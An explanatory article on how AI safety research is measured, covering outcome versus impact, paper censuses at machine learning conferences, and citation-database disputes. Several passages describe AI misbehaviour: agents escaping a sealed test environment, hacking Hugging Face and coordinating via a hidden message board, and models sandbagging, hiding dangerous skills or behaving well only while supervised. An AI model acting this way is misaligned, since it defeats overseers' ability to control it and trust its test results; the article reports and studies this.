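# How AI safety research is measured, and why no single metric fits its subfields

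## What AI safety research produces and what there is to measure

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Criminals already use AI models to break into computers, and other people use them to make fake sexual images of real people. Other harms have not happened and may never happen, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control and resisting their attempts to stop it. The researchers work at universities, AI companies, government institutes and nonprofit organisations, and many depend on grants. Donors and researchers want to know which of this work does any good. They have counted papers, citations, careers, grants and test scores, among other things, but have not agreed on a common measure, partly because the field's products are so different from each other.

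### Three subfields and what they make

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model is a network of billions of numbers that are set automatically during training. Its developers can read all of them and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Some interpretability researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole network. Others have settled for tools that work now, an approach called pragmatic interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey of technical AI safety research, gives probes and steering vectors as examples of this approach's output. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the network's internal activity, such as whether the model is lying. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to that activity to change the model's behaviour in a chosen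 direction. These tools are meant for people who monitor a model and want to catch a goal that its answers do not reveal.

AI control researchers study what monitoring and restrictions would let people safely get useful work out of an AI model even if it had bad aims and was working against them. One recent output is an investigation of an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that specialises in control, and METR, which evaluates what AI models can do. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises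 and found that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI was the first user of the findings, but any company that runs agents could learn from them.

AI governance is research on the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a joint list, issued in July 2026, of the research problems that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider most urgent. The contributors include staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. Casper and Mindermann describe the list as "not a policy document", and most of the problems are technical, but the intended users include officials and research funders. A separate part sorts the problems by policy area, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and child safety, so that governments can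 use the list when they set standards or fund research.

Recent products of AI safety research include a monitoring tool, an incident investigation and an international list of priorities. Measuring them on one scale requires first deciding what all three are for.

### From output to impact

In a hypothetical example, three researchers spend a year studying sandbagging, which is when a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly on it to look less dangerous than it is. They publish a paper with a new way to detect sandbagging, along with the code. The paper and code are their *output*, which is what a research group produces, including papers, reports, tools, tests and trained people.

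An AI company then builds a test from the paper and runs it on every new model before release. This is an *outcome*, a change in what other people do because of the output. A year later the test reveals that a model has been hiding its skill at designing pathogens. The company holds the model back, which prevents an attack that somebody would have carried out with it. Preventing the attack is the *impact*, the difference the output makes in the world, here mainly to the risk of serious harm from AI. *Productivity* is output or impact per unit of labour or money. Papers per researcher-year and risk reduction per million dollars are both productivity figures, and a group may look good on one and poor on the other.

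Work can stop at any point along this chain. Casper and Mindermann write that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. They consider the science of preventing AI-made images of child abuse fairly mature, but common standards, companies that adopt them, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove are still missing. In such cases, the research output has existed for some time, but much of the intended outcome has not followed.

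The chance that somebody else would have done the same work anyway also complicates measurement. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Suppose the company's models carry a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster, and the sandbagging test lowers it to 0.8 per cent. If nobody else would have thought of the test for two years, the paper reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points a year for two years, or about 0.4 points in total. If a rival group was six months away from publishing the same idea, the total is about 0.1 points. The paper, its citations and the company's use of it are identical in both cases. The fourfold difference comes entirely from what would have happened without the paper, which nobody can observe and somebody has to guess.

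Researchers' time needs the same treatment, since people who work on one thing are not working on another. This was disputed on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field argues, after Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, praised researchers who had taken on ambitious problems without success. A commenter who posts as Buck replied that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer networks, was probably bad for the field overall, mainly because it took people away from other work. That is one person's opinion, and checking it would require knowing what those people would have done instead. In the same comment, Buck was glad "ex ante" about another ambitious programme, the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, meaning that it was worth trying given what people knew at the start. Anyone who designs a measure also has to decide how to treat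 projects that were worth trying but failed, since a measure of results alone will count them as a waste.

Impact can't be measured directly, so people count a *proxy* for it, such as published papers, citations, companies that adopt a test, or grants. Funders often acknowledge this. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its account of recent grants, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), presents the dollar totals as "a proxy" for how many promising opportunities the staff are finding, and adds that moving money is only a means to making progress on the problems.

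### Why nobody can observe the final outcome

There is no record of an attack that did not take place, and the sandbagging test is only one possible reason for its absence. The would-be attacker may have lost interest or lacked the laboratory skills, the police may have intervened, a different safeguard may have worked, or the model may never have been as dangerous as the researchers feared. Medical researchers can isolate a drug's effect by giving it to a thousand patients and withholding it from a thousand others, but there is no control group for a global catastrophe. The worst harms also concern AI systems more capable than today's, so even a perfect observer would have to wait years for the result, long after the decisions that depended on it had been made.

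This applies to some harms more than others. People can count hacked companies and fake sexual images, and Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include better measurement of how often image-based abuse occurs and how it affects children. A before-and-after comparison is conceivable for harms like these, but not for the catastrophic risks that receive most of the philanthropic money.

Testing AI systems directly doesn't fully get around the problem, because the results predict real-world behavior much less reliably than crash tests do for cars. A laboratory crash resembles a real one, and a fault that slips through usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. Suppose researchers change how they train an AI model and then catch it deceiving them less often. The model may have become more honest, but the count of observed deceptions would also fall if it had become better at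 lying or at judging when it would get caught.

During testing, people can modify a model or shut it down, so a model with bad aims would have a strong reason to behave well until they no longer could. No experiment can safely reproduce that loss of control, so good behavior under supervision doesn't show how a model would behave after it. It is also unclear whether a method that works on a model of roughly human ability would still work on a far more capable one.

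A few years ago, researchers also faced a more basic obstacle. Models were too weak to deceive their supervisors in any interesting way, so there was little to study. Researchers now have plenty to study, but the behaviour they want to measure also interferes with the measurement. Casper and Mindermann report that behaviour undermining human control has become a major practical challenge for safety testing. One form of it is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. AI companies also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, so the people in charge may find it hard to check the supervision.

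### Hidden failure

It follows that a project can fail without anybody noticing, its own staff included. The term for this in the field is *hidden failure*, and a simple formula shows where it comes from:

impact = adoption × effectiveness

Adoption means that people use a project's output, and effectiveness means that their use of it lowers the risk. A lack of adoption is easy to see, because nobody downloads the tool or replies to the policy memo, but a lack of effectiveness can go unnoticed for years. A business that sells something useless usually finds out when customers stop paying, but a safety project has no customers of that kind. It may address a problem that has little to do with the main risk, offer a technically new solution that doesn't help, or carry out a good idea badly, and still gain users, citations and grants.

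The sandbagging test could do harm if newer models learn to recognise it and pass, because the reassured company would then release a model that it would otherwise have examined for another month. The test's effectiveness would then be negative, and because the formula multiplies effectiveness by adoption, each additional company that adopts the test would add to the harm.

Some guesses are still better than others. Experienced researchers can often say specifically why a proposed project will not help, usually by referring to a *threat model*, a specific account of how AI could cause serious harm. For example, if the danger is a model that hides its abilities, a better filter for rude language does not reduce it. But researchers also disagree about threat models, which leads them to disagree about the value of the work.

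### Who wants a measure

Donors have to decide what to fund before there is anything to measure. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation that will research alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). It also approved $10 million towards an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, and did so 12 days after the first conversation. Neither organisation had a research record, so the grantmakers, who investigate and recommend grants, had to judge the people and their plans. Only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. They also turn down many proposals that they consider good, so they need a way to rank good proposals.

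Directors of training programmes choose which people to train. Many run fellowships, in which newcomers do research under a mentor for some months, and the more selective ones admit fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Directors must also persuade donors that the places are worth funding, and they tend to do so with counts. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start new organisations, publishes three: 30 organisations and companies launched, 200 career changes supported, and $500 million in follow-on funding, which is money that a project attracts after its first grant. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's funders, records all three.

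Researchers, especially newcomers, want to know what to work on. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short research jobs in AI safety. Garg collected the projects on offer at four fellowships and sorted them by theme, treating each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, written with such readers in mind, organizes about 800 links by research approach and lists the standing criticisms of each approach, but it warns that each entry received only about two hours of work.

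Governments also pay for research. AI Forge, a joint programme of the American defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects including interpretability and control. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million to which companies and philanthropists contribute. Officials also have to decide which tests and standards to recommend to industry, and a ranking of research groups would not help them much with that.

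### The size of the field

Funding is growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's figures for the main funders, as of 1 November 2026, total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
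|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

These numbers are rough. The table counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and several entries are Manifund's best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund added up the public grant lists of two whole funds, which cover a somewhat different range of work. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

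The number of people is harder to estimate. AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. Both totals are estimates and probably too low, because they miss academics who do the same work under another name and cover Chinese institutes poorly. However, they also include some staff of broader organisations who spend little time on AI safety. No comparable count exists yet for 2026, when fellowship organisers expect their programmes alone to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates, many of them very junior. The number of safety papers at the big machine learning conferences has grown more than a hundredfold since 2019, faster than either staff numbers or funding.

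## Counting papers at three machine learning conferences, 2019 to 2026

Papers are the easiest research output to count. Machine learning researchers publish much of their peer-reviewed work at annual conferences rather than in journals, and the three best known are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2026 a team released a public tracker of the AI safety papers at all three. They used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort all 55,794 main-conference papers accepted since 2019 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, under AI safety.

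| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The team finished before NeurIPS 2026, which lowers the count for that year but probably has little effect on the share, because the share is similar at all three conferences. The share grew about 25-fold over the whole period, but the first year had only nine papers. From 2020, it grew about 12-fold. The near-tripling between 2023 and 2024 is more reliable because it involves hundreds of papers.

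Because safety papers are rare, even a good classifier can distort the count. If the model wrongly labeled 1% of the other papers as safety research, it would add more than 500 false ones, nearly a quarter of the total. The team published the model's reasoning for every safety paper so that anyone can check it, but their summary gives no error rate. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, an earlier count of company papers, also used a language model to assign categories. The researchers reviewed these and changed some, but a reader still reported missing papers.

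### Subfields and publishing habits

The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 subfields.

| Subfield | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | 164 |
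| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| AI control | 9 |
| Seven others | 124 |

There are 73 interpretability papers for every control paper, but the ratio of effort is surely much smaller. An interpretability project often produces a new method and experiments, which is what these conferences publish. Redwood Research's investigation of the OpenAI incident produced findings for a company, and governance researchers often write for officials. The tracker leaves out reports, preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which the team says make up a large part of safety work. The team presents its figures as showing how safety is entering mainstream AI research, not as a survey of the whole field.

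Some of the missing work is at the conferences under another label. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) applied a similar method to ten conferences and found only 21 safety papers on policy and governance. Silva classified another 183 papers on governance and law as ethics, because the study's definitions put regulation there. Similarly, a control paper on watching an untrusted model could reasonably be classified as monitoring. The low counts for control and governance are therefore a poor measure of how much work people do in those subfields, which is a reason to look at who adopts the work instead.

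Publishing habits can also make safety's share of research look too small. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share of Anthropic's output seemed to be falling steadily. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. Another commenter added that the companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so no one can tell from public documents what fraction of their work is on safety. Finke accepted the first correction and planned a new version.

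### Who wrote the papers

The tracker's team then searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check every match. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve had a confirmed link to at least one. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16 per cent, in 2026. The team estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and including these would raise the 2026 share by a point or two. The organisations on the list are publishing more every year, but researchers elsewhere account for most of the growth.

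This makes it risky to divide papers by staff. Between 2022 and 2025, the staff of AI safety organisations nearly tripled while the tracker's yearly count of safety papers rose from 48 to 744, so papers per person would have risen more than fivefold. But many of those 744 papers came from people outside the organisations, who aren't in the staff count, and this mismatch accounts for most of the apparent gain in productivity.

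The ranking of organisations also depends on the counting rule. When each paper counts only for the group that led it, the MATS fellowship comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic institute in Quebec, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When a paper counts for every organisation with an affiliated author, DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The first rule favours fellowships, because a fellowship gets credit for a paper that mentions it in the acknowledgements, whereas a company must have led the work.

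Coefficient Giving, under its old name, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund is second, with 10. An acknowledgement shows that the funder's money reached an author, but not whether the author would have written the paper without it.

### Safety's share of AI research

Other censuses give different shares, mainly because they cover different literature and define safety differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, covers all English-language AI research rather than a few conferences. Its report *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that there were about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2 per cent of AI research. An earlier ETO report, *The state of global AI safety research*, also estimated 2 per cent, for 2017 to 2022.

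For 2019 to 2023, the tracker has 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9 per cent. ETO's share is twice as high because its definition is broader. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, the term covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects, including work on explainability, bias, and robustness to noisy data. Work to stop a credit-scoring system from discriminating would count under this definition, but the tracker puts ethics and fairness in a separate class. Public policy research is less likely to qualify under ETO's definition, and research agendas do not qualify. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand and trained a classifier to imitate their labels, and they describe the results as estimates.

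A rough estimate from ETO's newer data puts safety research at just under 3 per cent of AI articles. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists nearly 200,000 articles on medical AI, roughly 10 per cent of all AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Both inputs are rounded, so this is only weak evidence that the safety share has begun to rise.

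Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety and ethics keywords and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also conducted a census, but included only papers on generative AI, which produces text or images.

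| Census | Literature covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2.8%, or 3.4% with mixed safety and ethics papers |
| ETO | English-language AI research, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5%, including reliability |

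None of these figures is the correct one. A writer can quote 2 per cent to argue that the world neglects AI safety, or 8.3 per cent for 2026 to argue that the field is established.

The count also depends on how central safety must be to a paper. Silva's model first picked out 3,172 safety papers, or 4.6 per cent, and then discarded those in which safety was only a side note, which left 2,182. A second language model agreed with the first on 85 per cent of such decisions across safety and ethics, but because most papers pass, the two would often agree by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

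The two counts agree more closely on the yearly trend than on the totals. Silva puts safety at 1.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2023, 4.0 in 2024 and 6.4 in 2025, and the tracker's figures are 1.5, 4.2 and 6.1. This is reassuring, but the counts aren't fully independent, because both rely on DeepSeek models and use four classes with almost identical names.

What counts as safety research also changes over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model, began as a safety topic and became a standard way to train chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Whether a census of safety papers shows a boom therefore depends largely on whether it classes this work as safety or as ordinary engineering.

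### The split between safety and ethics

Several of these definitions depend on distinguishing safety from ethics. Roughly, safety researchers worry about capable systems that deceive people or escape control, while ethics researchers worry about present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller tested how far apart the two groups are. Of the 6,442 papers in their sample, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together.

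In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same type. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, against 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics were connected this closely, so ethics researchers are at least as far from each other as from safety researchers.

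Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. This fell only to 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the network's general shape. Half of the authors in the network had mixed records, which suggests that the fields are less separate than the headline figure implies. The evidence that researchers tend to write with their own side is strong, but there is less support for the claim that contact depends on a few people.

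Silva objects to the line drawn between safety and ethics. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm that AI does to people or social groups (catastrophic risk alone did not count), against 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Silva argues that the accepted definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Silva acknowledges that the result is partly due to the method, because the definitions used to classify papers place most work on social bias under ethics. Silva therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers on race, regardless of class, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety. A funder who rewards safety papers will give little credit to research on discrimination, however much good that research does.

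### Why two counts disagree about 2020

Silva and the tracker's team agree closely on the number of safety papers but disagree about the topics of the early ones. In Silva's data, interpretability, combined with the small related category of monitoring, fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. The tracker's team say that adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022 and that interpretability overtook it in 2023. A donor could conclude from Silva's data that interpretability's share of safety research has been shrinking, but from the tracker team's account that it has been growing.

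Both counts start from the same 3,669 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, but Silva added 3,277 from five other conferences. Two of those, ACL and EMNLP, are about language, and researchers there were already studying what language models learn internally. Including them may explain part of interpretability's lead, but Silva does not break down the 2020 topics by conference, so it is unclear how much.

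Definitions probably explain more. Under Silva's rules, protecting a language model from hostile inputs is safety research, but protecting an image classifier from doctored pictures is reliability research. Most robustness work in 2020 was on image classifiers, so the rules exclude most of it. They make no such distinction for interpretability, where a study of how a toy network represents information still counts as safety research. Silva counted 127 adversarial robustness papers at ten conferences, while the tracker has 298 from three, though over two more years. The tracker's model seems to have counted more of the early robustness work as safety research.

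The numbers are also small, so moving a dozen papers between classes could reverse the order in either count. The 55.9 per cent is 19 papers out of 34, and Silva marks that year's shares as unstable. The tracker has only 105 safety papers for 2020 to 2022 combined. Interpretability is the largest subfield in both counts over their full periods.

A direct comparison also points to differing definitions. Silva matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and the new model gave only 27 per cent of them the same label. It put 31 per cent under reliability and 32 per cent under general machine learning. For ethics papers, the labels matched 81 per cent of the time. Roytburg and Miller had used an older, broader definition of safety that includes robustness and uncertainty. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) took a similarly broad view in its review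 of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. The largest group of these dealt with noise and outliers in data, which few funders of research on AI takeover would recognise as their field.

### Relevance to extreme risk

Even with a perfect definition of safety research, counting papers would give each one the same weight. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that a former trader new to the field built with Anthropic's model Claude. The former trader came away thinking that most of the papers were not substantive and that academics write them mainly to earn citations and jobs. This is a newcomer's impression, not a measurement, but the tracker's team has a similar concern and recommends that funders now try to improve the quality and relevance of safety research instead of only increasing the number of papers.

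The researchers wanted to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, but left the score out because language models judged it poorly and even human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. The count therefore gives a paper on a minor chatbot flaw the same weight as one that helps a company catch a deceptive model.

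## Citation counts and the dispute over which papers belong

Citation counts offer a possible way to give papers different weights. A citation shows that another researcher at least noticed the paper, and databases count citations automatically. But totaling the citations of AI safety research requires first deciding which papers are AI safety research. A few papers receive most of the citations, so one decision about a borderline paper can reorder a whole ranking.

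### A database for donors

In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess organisations by their research and to give later surveys of the field a starting point. It was a side project for which Riedel volunteered time and paid Deibel $20 an hour out of personal funds. Other people found the database useful, and it led to *AI Safety Papers*, a website for browsing the collection.

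The core of the database is about 360 works from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that focused at least partly on this problem, among them DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest in the field. These works are journal articles, conference papers, books, reports and preprints. The database also has roughly 570 items that are older, less formal or from other institutions, which Riedel and Deibel did not try to cover completely. To find works, they asked the organisations for lists, emailed some authors and went through earlier reviews. They took citation counts from Google Scholar and, when several organisations had supported a paper, split its citations equally among them.

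Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI turn out well and said something substantive about that challenge. It did not have to mention transformative AI, since some researchers avoid the subject for fear of looking odd to their colleagues. They excluded any paper that somebody would probably have written even without concern about transformative AI, because otherwise they would have had to include every paper on adversarial robustness, and there were far too many. The work also had to be aimed at researchers and be at least minimally serious, but it did not need peer review.

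These rules are hard to apply. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of 11 classification tasks for testing language models, includes the task of predicting whether a work counted as safety research in the database. Crowd workers received the inclusion rules and 50 labelled examples, and the most common answer of five workers was taken for each of 100 works. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the database, the workers scored 0.609, while always guessing the more common label scores 0.344. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reported a language model whose average score across all 11 tasks beat the workers'. However, a model that matches the database's labels only reproduces Riedel and Deibel's judgments, and Riedel described their rules as "subjective criteria we invented".

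The database also seemed to show that output of technical safety research fell in 2020, but whether it rose or fell, and by how much, depended on what Riedel and Deibel counted.

| Technical safety works counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Papers plus web content such as blog posts | 125 | 161 | +29% |

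The last row is a combined total that includes web content. It probably covers all organisations, although the wording is ambiguous. If so, web content rose from 33 items to 79, but Riedel and Deibel called their coverage of blog posts haphazard and noted that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. Papers from outside the safety organisations (the second row minus the first) rose from 19 to 32. A donor who looked only at the safety organisations would have seen a field in decline, but some of the work may have moved elsewhere or into other formats.

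Some of the fall may also be an artefact of delays in recording papers, since organisations often learn late about their own researchers' papers and a review article cannot list papers that came out after it. But these delays should also have affected research on policy and strategy, which did not fall. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic as a cause, found no convincing explanation, and warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. The later tracker of three machine learning conferences recorded a rise in safety papers from 9 to 26 between the same two years.

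They wrote that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and that a much-discussed paper is no more certain to be important than a trending topic on Twitter. They also expected borderline papers to dominate any ranking, because work connected to self-driving cars or to explaining today's models has a much wider audience. Dates also skewed the counts, because the database gave a published article its publication year. A decision theory paper that had been online since at least 2017 therefore counted as a 2020 paper, with three extra years of citations. By then MIRI kept most of its research private, so that work had no citations, whatever its quality.

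### Motive or result

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected to the rule about motives. The database included AugMix, a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others on making image classifiers more robust, but not *Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which had the same first author and year. That paper had four times as many citations as AugMix and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. Steinhardt worried that this kind of selection would mostly hurt junior PhD students, whose good work would go unrecognised.

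Riedel agreed that the database favoured work from safety organisations, since organisations could send lists and there was no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers. But Riedel thought Hendrycks's papers were borderline at best, because somebody would have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI.

The argument then turned to neural network verification. Researchers try to prove that a network will behave in a certain way, for example that no change to an image below a given size will alter the network's answer. Such a proof covers all attacks of that kind, not just the ones somebody has tested. Steinhardt named two groups that had opened up promising approaches, one around Eric Wong and Zico Kolter and the other around Aditi Raghunathan, whose co-authors included Steinhardt himself. The database left out Wong and Kolter's paper but included DeepMind papers on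 nearly the same topics, some of which followed up on it.

Steinhardt argued that if a few researchers at MIRI had worked on verification and the rest of academia had ignored them, their papers would probably have qualified. Wong, Kolter and Raghunathan had persuaded many other academics to work on it too, which seems strictly better, yet their papers did not qualify. Steinhardt concluded that a rule based on motive rewards organisations for their reputation, and suggested that the database should at least include early papers that started an important line of safety research.

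Riedel accepted the inconsistency but said that the imaginary MIRI papers should therefore be excluded too, along with most of the DeepMind papers. Riedel used "motivated" to mean that the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, not that the authors were altruistic. MIRI's researchers would have spelled out that connection, which would have helped a non-expert see it, or possibly misled them into seeing more than was there. Riedel thought an ideal database would also include papers for their results, but could not tell from the abstracts that the verification papers were notable. A high citation count would not be enough, because the citations would have to come from other safety papers, and tracing them for hundreds of papers was too much work for a side project.

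Steinhardt seems right that the rule, as applied, depended on affiliation. Riedel asked whether a paper would exist if nobody worried about transformative AI, but a donor needs to know whether it would exist without a particular organisation or grant. A verification paper written only to make image classifiers more reliable could fail Riedel's test even if nobody else would have written it for years. Steinhardt thought similar papers would probably have appeared within three years anyway, and considered it unreasonable to demand that a paper be harder to replace than that. However, Riedel had asked for a rule that two people without technical training could have applied to more than a thousand papers, and Steinhardt never supplied one.

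Keyword searches did not solve the problem either. In their count of the safety literature, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) left out verification because they could not find a search query that returned mostly relevant papers. AI models have since made it much easier to follow citations. The database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with about 350 papers. Its builder collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and had Claude read the 3,000 or so that clearly looked like safety research. The builder says the result leans towards the starting papers and contains too few blog posts. So the choice of the first 350 now partly determines which papers are included, as the rule about motives did in 2020.

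### Dividing by the field average

Even if everyone agreed on the list of papers, raw citation counts would favour some subfields over others. Researchers in a large field that publishes quickly and cites heavily will give each other more citations than researchers in a small one. Bibliometricians, who study the scientific literature statistically, correct for this with *field normalisation*:

normalised score = the paper's citations ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

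Haunschild, Daniels and Bornmann (2021), in *Scores of a specific field-normalized indicator calculated with different approaches of field-categorization*, give the example of a paper with 3 citations in a field where the average is 10.67. Its score is 3 divided by 10.67, or 0.28, where 1 is the world average. To rate a research group, analysts usually average or add up the scores of its papers. Some also compare each paper only with others of its type, because review articles tend to collect many citations. *Quantifying the impact of clinical-academic collaborations* (2026) uses a score of this kind from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of over 270 million scholarly works.

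The result of a citation count depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries of a field. Suppose a governance paper and an interpretability paper came out in the same year and now have 30 and 80 citations, respectively.

| Reference field | Average for the governance paper's field | Its score | Average for the interpretability paper's field | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research | 20 | 1.5 | 20 | 4.0 |
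| AI governance; interpretability | 10 | 3.0 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Regulation of advanced models; probes | 25 | 1.2 | 50 | 1.6 |

The order of the two papers depends on which papers they are compared with, even if no new papers or citations are added. The interpretability paper ranks far higher when both are compared with all AI research. If each is compared only with its own subfield, the governance paper ranks higher, because governance papers draw few citations on average and this one has three times as many as usual. With still narrower fields, the interpretability paper ranks higher again, because the governance paper is on the most cited topic in its subfield.

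None of the three rows is wrong. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, argue that there is no objective way to choose how broad a field should be, and call the choice a "normative decision". Narrowing the field removes differences that somebody could regard as unfair, but it also removes information. If every paper were its own field, every cited paper would score exactly 1. The second row is especially awkward for a donor choosing between interpretability and governance, because it compares each paper with its neighbours and so cancels out any difference in value between the two subfields.

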